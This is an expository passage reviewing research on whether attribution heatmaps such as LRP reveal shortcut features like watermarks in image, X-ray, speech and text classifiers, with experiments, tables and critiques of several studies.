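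The test was also considerably easier than a real search because Hinns and Martens had included "watermark" in the list of parts for the segmentation model to look for. The model can choose parts by itself, but then it may miss a small mark or mislabel it. Someone examining Pascal VOC in 2007 would have had to think of text as a possible part of a horse photograph. SpRAy needs no such list, so it could lead researchers to a strip of padding that they had added themselves and had not thought to check.

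## Experiments that plant a watermark and check what heatmaps show

A line of text in the corner of a photograph has sharp edges and is often the only lettering on a stretch of grass or sand. An attribution method might highlight the text because the classifier uses it, or only because it stands out. Researchers can tell which by adding a watermark themselves, so that they know which models were trained on images where it predicted the class, and then comparing the models' heatmaps.

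The suspicion that heatmaps reflect the picture more than the model was already prominent in 2018, when Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues published *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, or trained a network on shuffled labels, to see whether the heatmaps changed. With some methods the maps stayed similar, as Bacha and George (2025) recount in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023), a group that includes several of LRP's developers, disputed how much the random-weights test proves. They argued that randomising a network's upper layers leaves strong signals from the lower layers in place, so even a good heatmap should stay partly the same.

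### Cats, dogs and a watermark

In *Feature salience* (February 2026), Clark, Oliveira and colleagues tested the lesson that many people had drawn from the horse photographs. They took 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs, shrank them to 128 by 128 pixels and made three versions of the collection. In the first, 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures had a pale, translucent logo with text across the upper part. In the second, half of the pictures of each animal had the logo. The third had no watermarks.

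The researchers trained small convolutional networks on each version, using five random divisions of the pictures and five random starting points for each. The resulting networks appear in the table as "shortcut", "balanced" and "clean", with their AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) in percent. AUROC is the probability that a network gives a randomly chosen dog a higher dog score than a randomly chosen cat, so guessing would give 50%.

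| Networks | Tested with watermark on 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | Tested with watermark on half of each | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| Balanced | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| Clean | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

The shortcut networks' score fell by 13 points when the watermark no longer distinguished dogs from cats, so they had been using it. They had also been using the animals, since a rule based on the watermark alone would have scored only 80 on the 80/20 pictures.

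Clark and colleagues then computed heatmaps for every test picture with and without the watermark. They used five attribution methods: Deconvolution, which passes a signal backwards through the network and keeps only its positive parts; Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients on a path from a blank image to the photograph; Gradient SHAP, which approximates a game-theory method for dividing credit; LRP with the stabilised rule; and LRP with the alpha-beta rule. For comparison, they applied an edge-detection filter, which doesn't use a network.

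To measure how much a heatmap highlighted the watermark, they compared the average importance of the watermark's pixels with that of all pixels:

$$\text{RIW} = \frac{\frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{p \in W} |a_p|}{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{p} |a_p|}$$

Here $a_p$ is the attribution score of pixel $p$, $W$ is the set of watermark pixels and $D$ is the number of pixels in the picture. The watermark covered 1,983 of the 16,384 pixels, about 12%. A ratio of 2 therefore means the watermark received about 24% of the total importance, and the highest possible ratio is about 8.3.

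If heatmaps mainly showed which features a network had learned were informative, the ratio should have been high for the shortcut networks and close to 1 for the others. The table gives the average ratios.

| Method | Shortcut networks | Balanced networks | Clean networks | Same area without the watermark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.37 | 1.29 | 1.77 | 1.05–1.24 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.85 | 1.68 | 2.38 | 1.04–1.19 |
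| Gradient SHAP | 1.83 | 1.67 | 2.32 | 1.04–1.18 |
| LRP, stabilised rule | 1.91 | 1.71 | 2.25 | 1.07–1.20 |
| LRP, alpha-beta rule | 2.03 | 1.70 | 3.03 | 0.98–1.14 |

In most cases, the heatmaps gave the watermark roughly twice the average importance, regardless of how the researchers had trained the network. The edge filter gave it about 1.7 times the average. The highest ratios came from the clean networks, which were trained without watermarks. Moving the watermark to a random position in each picture gave similar results.

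Clark and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in the ratio each factor explained. Whether the test picture had a watermark explained 45 to 67%, depending on the method. Whether the watermark had been informative in training, which is how the shortcut and balanced networks differed, explained at most 3%. They conclude that importance depends mainly on salience, meaning how much a feature stands out in the picture, and only slightly on what a network has learned.

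### How strong the result is

The 3% figure understates the effect of training because it includes pictures without a watermark, for which all the networks had ratios near 1. Most of the variation therefore comes from adding the watermark. For the watermarked pictures alone, a rough estimate from the published averages and standard errors is that the difference between shortcut and balanced networks explains about 15% of the variation for the stabilised LRP rule and 19% for the alpha-beta rule. That is still too little for a person to tell from one heatmap which kind of network produced it.

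The high ratios for the clean networks are also less damaging than they first appear. These networks scored 89.8 on pictures without watermarks but 84.7 when most dogs had one and most cats did not. The unfamiliar mark evidently changed their scores, apparently by making marked animals look more like cats. LRP aims to show what contributed to a score, so it should highlight the mark here. Anyone who concluded from the heatmap that the network had learned a shortcut in training would be wrong, but the network's sensitivity to the mark is still a weakness.

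The balanced networks provide better evidence for the salience explanation. Their AUROC stayed between 88.6 and 89.2 on all three test sets, so the watermark had little overall effect on how they ranked the animals. Yet most of the methods gave the watermark about 1.7 times the average importance. Clark and colleagues had pairs of pictures that differed only in the watermark, but they do not report how much each network's score changed within a pair, which would have shown whether the watermark's importance matched its effect on individual pictures.

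A second experiment changed the brightness of whole pictures. The researchers represented each pixel in 15,000 photographs of animals and 15,000 of vehicles by its hue, lightness and saturation. For one set of networks, they darkened half the animals and brightened half the vehicles. These networks reached an AUROC of 96.8, but only 64.3 when brightness no longer distinguished the classes. Four of the five methods gave the lightness values more importance in brightened pictures and less in darkened ones, whether or not brightness had been useful in training. The fifth, deconvolution, gave lightness slightly more importance in both darkened and brightened pictures, but only for the networks that had learned to use it, which is closer to what a search for shortcuts requires.

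### Inverted colours

The watermark brightened the pixels beneath it, and image files normally store bright pixels as high numbers. Clark and colleagues therefore repeated the watermark experiment with the numbers reversed, so that 0 was the brightest value and 1 the darkest. The pictures contained the same information, and the networks performed almost exactly as before. The shortcut networks' AUROC again fell from 92 to 78 when the watermark stopped being informative.

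But with Gradient SHAP and the stabilised LRP rule, the watermark now lowered the importance of the area it covered for all three kinds of network. Integrated Gradients gave the same result for the shortcut and balanced networks. With deconvolution and the alpha-beta rule, the watermark still raised the area's importance.

A model with one pixel shows how this can happen. Suppose its score is $2x$, where $x$ is the pixel's brightness. A pixel with $x = 0.9$ contributes the whole score of 1.8. If brightness is encoded in reverse, as $x' = 1 - x$, the same pixel has the value 0.1 and the same model becomes $2 - 2x'$. The score is still 1.8, but the pixel now contributes −0.2 and the constant contributes 2. A method that multiplies values by weights gives the pixel one-ninth as much importance, although every photograph gets the same score as before.

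The shortcut networks relied on the watermark under both numbering schemes, but under the reversed one, three of the five methods gave the watermark's area less importance when the watermark was present than when it was missing. Someone using those methods could have overlooked the shortcut because of an arbitrary choice about how to store colours, which is a more serious problem than a heatmap that highlights too much.

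### Suppressors

A model can also use a feature that tells it nothing about the label. A suppressor is a feature with no statistical link to the label that helps a model remove noise from another feature. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives a simple example with two measurements, where $s$ is the signal of interest and $d$ is a disturbance:

$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d, \qquad s = x_1 - x_2$$

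The second measurement contains only the disturbance, but a model needs it to recover the signal. In a photograph, $x_1$ might be the brightness of a patch of fur beneath a watermark, and $x_2$ the brightness that the watermark adds to a black background next to it. If the fur has brightness 0.5 and the watermark adds 0.3, then $x_1 = 0.8$ and $x_2 = 0.3$. The model subtracts $x_2$ from $x_1$ to recover the fur's brightness of 0.5. Multiplying values by weights assigns 0.8 to the fur and −0.3 to the background, so the heatmap highlights a piece of watermark that contains no information about the animal.

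According to *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024), LRP is one of several popular methods that highlight suppressors. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) reports that such methods do not distinguish suppressors from confounded features, which are linked to the label by a common cause. The copyright tag is a confounded feature because the source of a photograph determined both the text and the likely subject. A developer might want to remove a model's reliance on the tag, but stopping a model from using a suppressor could make it less accurate.

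*cc-Shapley* (2026) points out that features can carry information in combination that none of them carries alone, so a heatmap need not highlight only features that predict the label by themselves. In the example above, the heatmap correctly shows that the model uses $x_2$. It misleads only if someone reads this as evidence of a shortcut.

Removing the whole watermark shows whether the model uses it as a suppressor or a shortcut. Without it, the fur has its own brightness of 0.5 and the background has 0, so the model still gets 0.5. The score doesn't change because the suppressor and the disturbance are removed together, whereas removing a shortcut would change it. The edits to the horse and car pictures changed the Fisher vector classifier's decisions, so the tag was not just a suppressor.

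Suppression was probably not the main reason for the high ratios in the cat and dog experiment either. Training rewarded only the balanced networks for learning to subtract the watermark, but every method gave the watermark more importance in the clean networks.

### A watermark that heatmaps did not highlight

Hinns and Martens got a different result with horses and zebras. The watermark ranked low in their heatmaps when the network had trained without it, and near the top when many of the zebra pictures used for training had it. All their test pictures had a watermark, so the rise cannot be due only to how much it stands out.

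Some of the difference may come from how the two teams averaged the scores. Clark and colleagues dropped the sign of each pixel's score before averaging, whereas Hinns and Martens dropped it afterwards, which let positive and negative scores within a part cancel. If four pixels on the edges of a letter have scores of 3, −3, 2 and −2, the first method gives an average importance of 2.5 and the second gives 0. If all four support the same class, with scores of 3, 3, 2 and 2, both methods give 2.5. Sharp edges might well produce scores with mixed signs in a network that does not use a mark and more consistent signs in one that does, but neither team tested this.

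The comparisons also differed. A zebra's stripes are at least as conspicuous as most watermarks, so a method that favours sharp edges could rank the animal above the watermark regardless of training. Hinns and Martens trained only one network for each share of marked pictures, while Clark and colleagues trained 25 of each kind. Together, the experiments suggest that conspicuous marks have an advantage even when a network doesn't rely on them, and that reliance can raise the mark's importance score further. How visible that rise is depends on the method and on how researchers summarise the scores.

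### What the salience objection means for the horses

Clark and colleagues present their study as a test of the conclusion Lapuschkin and colleagues drew from the horse heatmaps. In their view, the tag was both informative and conspicuous, and people credited LRP with detecting that it was informative when the method may have responded to how conspicuous it was.

The heatmaps may highlight the tag only because it is visually salient, and nobody has ruled this out with the heatmaps alone. The most direct control would be to train another Fisher vector classifier on photographs without tags and compute its heatmaps for the tagged horses. If they still highlighted the corner, salience would be a sufficient explanation. A simpler control would use the original classifier, which has a separate detector for each class. Many of the horse photographs also contain people, so researchers could compare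 the horse and person heatmaps for the same picture. Text that mattered only for horses should stand out only in the horse heatmap. The published accounts do not describe either comparison.

The deep network's heatmap for the same tagged photograph placed the relevance on the horse and rider, which is partial evidence that the tag was not conspicuous enough to be highlighted in every heatmap. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers used the stabilised rule for the Fisher vector classifier and the alpha-beta rule for the deep network. They also gave the deep network a smaller copy of the picture, in which the text would have been harder to see. In the cat and dog experiment, the alpha-beta rule highlighted unfamiliar watermarks more strongly than any other method. That makes it more notable that it did not highlight the tag here, although the horse may simply have been more conspicuous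 than a line of small print.

The new results also may not apply directly to the Fisher vector classifier. Clark and colleagues studied only convolutional networks, which work on pixel values. The Fisher vector classifier uses SIFT descriptors, which record only changes in brightness and are scaled to a standard length, so strong contrast alone does not make a descriptor larger. The classifier's simpler scoring also keeps relevance closer to the actual calculation. These differences don't rule out salience, since a patch of lettering can still have a descriptor that deviates strongly from the typical patterns.

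The ratio in the cat and dog experiment leaves out the sign of the relevance, so it would be the same whether the watermark counted as evidence for a dog, against it, or both in different pixels. The horse heatmaps, by contrast, showed positive relevance for "horse" in the corner. Keeping the signs might have separated the shortcut networks from the balanced ones more clearly.

The paper misdescribes the earlier work in two ways. It refers to a "horse vs. car classification task", but the classifier covered 20 classes, and the car picture was only one of the later edits. It also says that its LRP settings were the ones that had highlighted the tag, but the earlier work used those alpha-beta settings for the deep network, whose heatmap did not highlight the tag. The heatmap that did came from the Fisher vector classifier, with a stabiliser of 100. These errors do not affect the cat and dog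 results, but they make the experiment look more like a repetition of the horse study than it was.

Lapuschkin and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. The strongest answer is in their original study, which tested the tag's effect without a heatmap by editing the horse and car pictures. Adding or removing the tag changed the classifier's decision, which salience cannot explain. The objection therefore does not refute the finding that the classifier relied on the tag, but it weakens the claim that the heatmap had established this before anyone edited a picture.

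### Confirming a suspected cue

Heatmaps are easiest to use when a researcher already suspects a particular feature, but planting a mark can show how much they miss even then. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) collected photographs of similar bird species and assigned the labels at random, so the birds themselves did not predict the labels. They then altered only the pictures with one of the two labels, for example by adding a watermark, blurring an area or changing its brightness, so a network could do well only by using the alteration.

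Of 100 networks, 70 reached an accuracy above 95%. None of the five methods consistently put all the importance in the area that the researchers could alter, as a perfect heatmap would have. The best, SHAP, put an average of 69% there when the area covered 40% of the picture, compared with 40% for a random heatmap. The study did not include LRP.

A heatmap can also seem to confirm a shortcut that a model does not have. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) measured this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital's initials, a striped pattern or a blurred background to pictures in one class of each dataset. They counted a model as relying on the feature if adding it to pictures from other classes made the model assign more than 85% of them to the marked class.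 A model counted as normal only if the figure was below 10% for all three features.

They then compared heatmaps using structural similarity, a measure that is 1 for identical images and, by their estimate, close to 0 for unrelated ones. The table gives their results for the hospital initials on hand X-rays, where the task was to estimate bone age.

| Heatmaps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
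|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut model on a marked X-ray, and an ideal map showing only the mark | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal model on a marked X-ray, and the same ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Shortcut and normal models on the same unmarked X-ray | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The shortcut model's heatmaps resembled the ideal map only slightly more closely than the normal model's did. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient method even scored slightly lower for the model that used the mark (0.71) than for the one that did not (0.76).

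One remedy is to compare the suspected model with another trained on data where the shortcut doesn't help. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) describes such a method, OSCAR, which divides each image into regions, ranks them by attribution and compares the ranking with that of a model trained on balanced data. A conspicuous region should rank highly in both models, so a difference between the rankings is better evidence of something learned. But OSCAR requires a balanced dataset and a label for the attribute that might be acting as a shortcut, and a researcher who has both has already done much of the work of identifying the problem. For a visible mark, it is usually simpler to remove it and run the model again.

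### Discovering an unsuspected cue

An intervention test requires someone to think of a feature to change, but Bach and colleagues found the copyright text without looking for it. Adebayo and colleagues studied what happens when people don't know which feature to suspect. Their study had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. The participants saw the output of a dog breed classifier, with or without an explanation, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the classifier for use. The researchers told only some of them about possible spurious features.

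Participants who received no explanation or warning gave both the normal and the shortcut models a median rating of 4. With SmoothGrad heatmaps and no warning, the median was 4 for normal models and 3 for shortcut models. The heatmaps seem to have made people more cautious, but they did not lead them to reject the shortcut models, since 3 is the middle of the scale. With both heatmaps and a warning, the median for shortcut models was still 3. The only group to reject the shortcut models, with a median of 2, had a warning and a different kind of explanation called TCAV. TCAV measures how strongly a network's output depends on a concept that the user specifies.

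Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that the similarity measures were hard to interpret. In their own toy test, perfect heatmaps scored 1.000 on the measure for known marks, and heatmaps of pure noise still scored 0.965.

They instead trained a classifier to tell from a heatmap whether a network relied on a planted feature. For each kind of feature, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not, all on simple computer-generated shapes. They trained the classifier on heatmaps from 70 networks in each group and tested it on heatmaps from the other 30. With Integrated Gradients, the classifier was right for 72 to 83% of heatmaps on one dataset and 99 to 100% on the other, compared with 50% for random guessing.

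It did almost as well on the second dataset when the picture had no planted feature and showed a shape from an unaffected class. People could see nothing unusual in those heatmaps. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that heatmaps depend almost entirely on the picture, since a test picture has the same conspicuous features for every network. At least for these simple shapes, the heatmaps evidently contained a lot of information about training that people could not see.

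But the classifier had learned from 140 networks whose status the researchers already knew. No such examples exist for an artifact that nobody suspects. The result shows that heatmaps contain clues to a hidden shortcut, but it does not show how to find those clues without already knowing about the shortcut.

A tendency to highlight conspicuous things may even help with discovery, because a bright patch in the corner of a heatmap makes people look away from the horse. If the patch is a false lead, editing the picture will quickly show this. The amount of checking depends on the number of false leads, and the cat and dog results suggest there could be a great many in a collection full of captions and logos.

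### Clearing a model of shortcuts

A heatmap that highlights only the animal is weak evidence that a model has no shortcut, because the picture may not contain the cue the shortcut relies on.

Bacha and George showed in October 2025 that a heatmap can fail to reveal a network's reliance on a watermark. They trained a network to distinguish sheep from cows, after adding a red square to the bottom-right corner of training pictures of sheep. The test pictures had no squares, and the network often mistook sheep for cows. For one of these mistakes, they made a heatmap with Grad-CAM, a method that shows which areas of a picture most influenced the output. It mainly highlighted the sheep. The network had made the mistake because the square was missing, and a heatmap can't highlight something that isn't in the picture.

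The same problem would arise with a picture of an untagged horse that the Fisher vector classifier failed to recognise. The heatmap for that picture could show weak evidence from the animal and the grass, but not that adding the tag would have raised the score. Bach and colleagues could find the tag because some of the test pictures had it. If all the tagged pictures had been in the training half, no test heatmap would have shown the tag.

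Adebayo and colleagues had tried to measure this difficulty by comparing shortcut and normal models on unmarked pictures. They concluded that the heatmaps would not reveal the hospital initials, but their numbers are ambiguous. Similarities of 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the methods count as weak on the paper's own scale, so the heatmaps did differ between the models. However, they did not show what caused the difference. The methods also struggled to reveal the blurred background, even in pictures that contained it, because blur has no outline for a heatmap to trace.

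Bacha and George propose looking at the training pictures instead. Their method first finds the training pictures that most affected a test result. For each picture, it computes the direction in which the network's weights would have to change to reduce its error, and then measures how closely two such directions agree:

$$S = \cos\!\left(\nabla_\theta L_{\text{test}},\, \nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}}\right)$$

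Here $L$ is the error on a picture and $\theta$ is the network's weights. If $S$ is close to 1, learning from the training picture also reduces the error on the test picture, and if $S$ is negative, learning from one increases the error on the other. The method then makes a heatmap of the training picture by computing how $S$ changes with each pixel. For the misclassified sheep, the most influential training pictures were sheep with the red square, and their heatmaps highlighted the square.

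In a larger test, the researchers trained 17 networks on a small dataset of dogs, ships and cars, each with a coloured patch on a different share of the dog pictures, from 0 to 100%. As the share rose, the networks increasingly mistook ships with the patch for dogs, and more of the highest scores in the training heatmaps fell on the patch. But the test ships had the patch too, so this experiment did not test whether the method can trace a cue missing from the test picture. The sheep example did test this, but the researchers illustrate it with a single test picture. Their method also uses gradients to draw its heatmaps, and they did not check whether a conspicuous patch unrelated to the label would get high scores too.

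## Artifacts found in other datasets and how each was found

Since discovering the copyright tag in the horse photographs, researchers have found classifiers that rely on artifacts in ImageNet, chest X-rays, recorded speech and written sentences. Some of these artifacts first showed up in heatmaps. In other cases, researchers started from a failed test on new data, a search of the training examples or a suspicion about how the data was assembled.

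### Clustered heatmaps on ImageNet

Lapuschkin and colleagues could compare the eigenvalues of 20 Pascal VOC classes by eye, but ImageNet has 1,000 classes. In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2020), Anders, Weber and colleagues, including Lapuschkin and Samek, therefore used a program to rank the classes. It clustered the LRP heatmaps of VGG-16, a standard convolutional network, within each class and gave the class a separability score, which is high when the clusters lie far apart compared with the spread inside them. The researchers looked through the clusters and found groups of pictures with something odd in common.

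| Class | Shared feature |
|---|---|
| Carton | Chinese characters across the middle; a watermark in Latin letters at the bottom right |
| Garbage truck | A watermark in the bottom-left corner |
| Mountain bike | A grey border and a watermark |
| Laptop | The same computer-drawn lid, seen from the same angle on a white background |
| Stole | Mannequin heads; rounded picture corners |
| Swimming trunks | Men's upper bodies |

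To check the ranking, the team looked for artifacts by eye in the 20 highest-scoring classes, the 20 lowest-scoring ones and 63 chosen at random. The score predicted artifacts well among the highest-scoring classes but was about as good as guessing elsewhere, so a low score did not guarantee that a class was free of them. A distinct cluster did not always indicate a fault either, since the two most distinct clusters for swimming trunks contained good pictures of swimming trunks.

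The researchers also planted an artifact in handwritten digits. They trained ten networks, each on a dataset in which a fifth of the examples of one digit had a special colour. SpRAy exposed most of the colours the networks had learned to use, but missed the one used for 8. The network for 8 often misclassified other coloured digits as 8s, yet its heatmaps did not form separate groups.

### Removing a learned artifact

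Anders and colleagues also tried to stop networks from using the artifacts they had found. One of their methods, A-ClArC, adds the artifact to training pictures of other classes and continues training. Suppose a dataset has 100 classes of 1,000 pictures each, and Chinese characters appear only on 200 pictures of cartons, so every picture with the characters shows a carton. Adding the characters to 200 pictures in each of the other classes brings the number of marked pictures to 20,000, of which 200, or 1%, show cartons. Cartons also make up 1% of the whole dataset, so the characters no longer help identify them.

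The researchers trained VGG-16 in this way for ten more rounds on 100 ImageNet classes, and trained a control network the same way on unaltered pictures. They then tested both networks with each artifact pasted onto every validation picture. With a jigsaw pattern, the control network's accuracy collapsed, while the treated network got about half the pictures right. Treatment also clearly helped with the Chinese characters, and it did not visibly reduce accuracy on unaltered pictures.

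By contrast, pasting the garbage truck watermark onto every picture hardly affected either network, although the heatmaps had highlighted it strongly. The mark may still have helped the network recognise garbage trucks without changing how it classified other objects. But a clear cluster of heatmaps was evidently a poor guide to how much this mark could disrupt classification.

Another method, P-ClArC, needs no further training of the network. It changes the activations in one layer, the list of numbers $x$ that the layer passes on. A linear classifier first learns to tell pictures with the artifact from pictures without it, which gives a direction $v$ of length 1 along which the two groups differ. The method then replaces $x$ with

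$$h(x) = x - v\,(v^{\top}x) + v\,(v^{\top}z)$$

where $z$ is the average activation for pictures without the artifact. If there are only two numbers, $v$ points along the first and clean pictures average 2 there, then activations of (9, 5) become (2, 5).

The team tried this on ISIC 2019, a collection of skin photographs with a known artifact: colourful sticking plasters appear only beside harmless moles. Adding the plaster direction to a late layer raised the average probability of "harmless mole" from 0.51 to 0.94 and cut the probability of the correct diagnosis from 0.97 to 0.11. P-ClArC restored both probabilities almost exactly.

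That recovery is weaker evidence than it looks because the test adds the same direction that the method removes. For any amount $c$, $h(x + cv) = h(x)$, so the correction would largely undo the change even if $v$ had nothing to do with plasters. Anders and colleagues recognised the problem and used heatmaps to check that $v$ matched the plasters, but they show only three example photographs.

On Adience, a dataset of faces, the network used shirt collars as a sign of "male", one of several biases in this dataset that earlier work had partly identified with LRP. Suppressing the collar direction went too far, because it also reduced the relevance of uncovered ears. Overall accuracy fell. Some loss is expected because the test pictures contain collars too, but it is hard to tell how much came from the collars and how much from legitimate features.

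### Planting characters to see which classes respond

The clustered heatmaps had linked Chinese characters to cartons. Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023), in *Mark My Words*, investigated which other classes they affected, and did so without heatmaps. They took 998 ImageNet pictures and made copies with seven random characters in a random place, using Chinese, Latin, Hindi and numeric characters in turn. For each of 20 networks, they measured how well every output separated the marked copies from the originals. If $A$ is the AUROC for an output, its sensitivity is

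$$d = \max(A,\, 1-A)$$

The second term covers outputs that the characters suppress. A value of 0.5 means an output does not distinguish the two sets, and a value of 1 means it separates them perfectly.

Latin letters and digits mainly raised the outputs for classes that normally contain text, such as "web site" and "book jacket". Chinese characters had a much stronger effect, raising the outputs for monitors, brooms, aprons and safes as well as cartons. In GoogLeNet, 285 of the 1,000 outputs were sensitive to Chinese characters.

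A network with a sensitive "broom" output may not call a marked picture a broom, because another output may still be higher. A 2022 study by Li and colleagues, which Bykov and colleagues cite, provides better evidence of practical harm. Adding transparent Chinese watermarks to ImageNet's validation pictures lowered the networks' performance by 10.6% on average.

Developers often reuse ImageNet networks for other tasks, so the fault can spread. Bykov and colleagues kept most of one network fixed and trained a new final layer for a different collection of photographs. Leaving out the 0.5% of features most sensitive to Chinese characters made the new outputs much less sensitive to them, and leaving out up to 10% had no significant effect on accuracy. ImageNet training can evidently introduce artifacts of its own, although Lapuschkin and colleagues had credited it with helping their deep network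 ignore the horse tag.

### Deleting one piece of a picture at a time

Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, searched ImageNet without choosing an artifact in advance. A vision transformer cuts a picture into square patches and turns each into a unit called a token. The networks they used had 196 tokens per picture and could still run with some missing. The researchers deleted one token at a time and recorded how far the network's confidence in the correct class fell. These drops form a kind of heatmap, made without painting over any part of the picture.

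They then compared tokens inside and outside the object's bounding box in two ways. The average index divides the mean influence outside the box by the mean influence inside it, much like the ratio that failed to single out the horses. The maximum index compares only the most influential token on each side:

$$\text{M-TSI} = \frac{\max_{k\,\in\,\text{outside}} \Delta_k}{\max_{k\,\in\,\text{inside}} \Delta_k}$$

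Here $\Delta_k$ is the fall in confidence after deleting token $k$. Suppose a horse's box covers 60 tokens with an average influence of 0.02 and a maximum of 0.10. Two tokens outside the box, on a line of text, have an influence of 0.20 each, and the other 134 tokens outside it have none. The average index is (0.40 / 136) / 0.02, or about 0.15, which suggests that the network relies mostly on the horse. The maximum index is 0.20 / 0.10 = 2, which suggests that it relies on the text.

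Kang and colleagues found photographs with high maximum scores in which the most influential tokens lay on watermarks, but they give only examples, not a count. The classes with the highest average scores had more ordinary problems. Among pictures that all three of their networks classified correctly, these classes were space bars, ice hockey pucks and ping-pong balls. After examining several hundred high-scoring pictures, the researchers blamed badly drawn boxes, tiny objects, people standing near sports equipment and classes that look almost the same.

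The carton class is not in the published lists of the ten highest-scoring classes. Characters printed across the middle of a picture would often fall inside the bounding box, where this measure counts them as part of the object. Deleting one token at a time may also understate the effect of a mark that covers several tokens, because the rest of the mark stays visible.

### COVID-19 in chest X-rays

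Early in the pandemic, many groups trained networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. They often took positive X-rays from one source and negative X-rays from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020; journal version 2021) reproduced this approach and tested the results.

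DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to detect COVID-19 on two datasets. The first combined 408 COVID-19 X-rays from publications and websites with 112,120 X-rays from a single US hospital. The second came entirely from the Valencia region of Spain, which they expected to reduce the problem of mixed sources. The networks reached AUROCs of 0.992 and 0.995 on new X-rays from the dataset they had trained on, but only 0.76 and 0.70 on X-rays from the other dataset.

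This failed test was the first sign that the networks relied on shortcuts, and the researchers then used heatmaps to identify them. Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* gives the same order of events. The heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the edges of the picture, arrows added for publication and the small markers that label the left or right side of the body. These markers had different styles in the two sources.

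The researchers then trained a separate program to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. It often changed the same markers and edges that the heatmaps had highlighted, and this evidence was partly independent of the heatmaps because the program learned from the X-rays themselves. Chest X-rays all show the body in roughly the same position, so simply averaging the images from each source also made the differences in markers and borders visible.

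To test the markers, DeGrave and colleagues swapped them between a positive and a negative X-ray. The negative X-ray's log odds of COVID-19 rose from −13.86 to −0.01, which takes the probability from about one in a million to about one half. Only 4 of 1,000 swaps of random patches had a larger effect, according to the published p-value. The positive X-ray's log odds fell from 10.00 to 4.37, which is still a probability of almost 99%. Moving the shoulders in a negative X-ray to the top corners, where they tend to be in positive ones, also raised its score, though the probability stayed below 1%. These edits confirm that the network used both the markers and the shoulder position, and suggest that it could also rely on other cues.

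Testing on other hospitals' data can also miss a shortcut that works in both datasets. The team found, for example, that networks could recognise a patient's sex across hospitals. If more men than women had COVID-19 in both datasets, a network could improve its score just by recognising sex, and so appear to generalise. A heatmap might not expose this either, because signs of sex could be spread across much of the X-ray.

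### A watermark that nobody can hear

Some speech generators add an inaudible watermark to everything they produce so that others can identify it as synthetic. Human recordings usually have no watermark. *The Watermark Shortcut* (Müller and Debus, June 2026) showed that a detector trained on both kinds of speech can learn to classify speech as fake based on the watermark.

They established this by comparing two detectors, without using heatmaps. They trained both on the same real and synthetic speech, but added a watermark called PerTh to one detector's synthetic training clips. The table gives each detector's equal error rate in percent, which is the error rate at the threshold where it misses fakes as often as it wrongly flags real speech. Lower is better, and guessing gives 50.

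| Test speech | Trained without watermarks | Trained with watermarked fakes |
|---|---|---|
| Only the fakes watermarked | 10.7 | 0.7 |
| No watermarks | 13.8 | 31.2 |
| Only the real speech watermarked | 16.4 | 74.6 |
| Both watermarked | 12.9 | 17.4 |
| Other recordings, no watermarks | 18.7 | 27.4 |

The flawed detector would have looked nearly perfect on an ordinary benchmark with watermarked fakes. But at its normal threshold, it flagged 58% of watermarked real recordings as fake, compared with 0.3% for the other detector. Two other detector designs showed the same pattern.

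Müller and Debus then tested a commercial detector on 100 real English clips. It wrongly flagged 4 as fake without a watermark and 13 with the PerTh watermark. These numbers are small, but the vendor confirmed that its training data contained a lot of PerTh-watermarked speech. The detector still caught nearly all fakes after the watermark was removed, so it had also learned genuine signs of synthesis. Müller is also affiliated with Resemble AI, whose speech generator adds PerTh by default.

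A heatmap would probably have helped little here, because even if it had highlighted the right parts of a recording, a person listening to them would have heard nothing unusual. The researchers used a remedy similar to A-ClArC, training a new detector on every clip both with and without the watermark. The error rate on speech without watermarks fell from 31.2 to 14.4, close to that of the detector trained on clean speech. Watermarking real speech changed the new detector's false alarm rate by less than one percentage point.

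### Searching the data first

In *UNMASK* (August 2026), Ravuru and Srivastava search a text collection for suspicious patterns before they examine any classifier. They work mainly with MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for which a classifier has to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither.

A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false. One program might check whether the second sentence contains "never". The system runs each program on the data and keeps the patterns that are linked to a label in two separate parts of it. It measures the link by an odds ratio, which is 2.86 for "never" and contradiction. If a third of the sentence pairs without the word were contradictions, about 59% of those with it would be.

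The system tests a classifier only after that. A language model rewrites sentences to remove the pattern while keeping the relationship between them, and another model checks the result. If the classifier's probability for the label linked to the pattern falls by enough on average, the system flags the classifier as having used the pattern.

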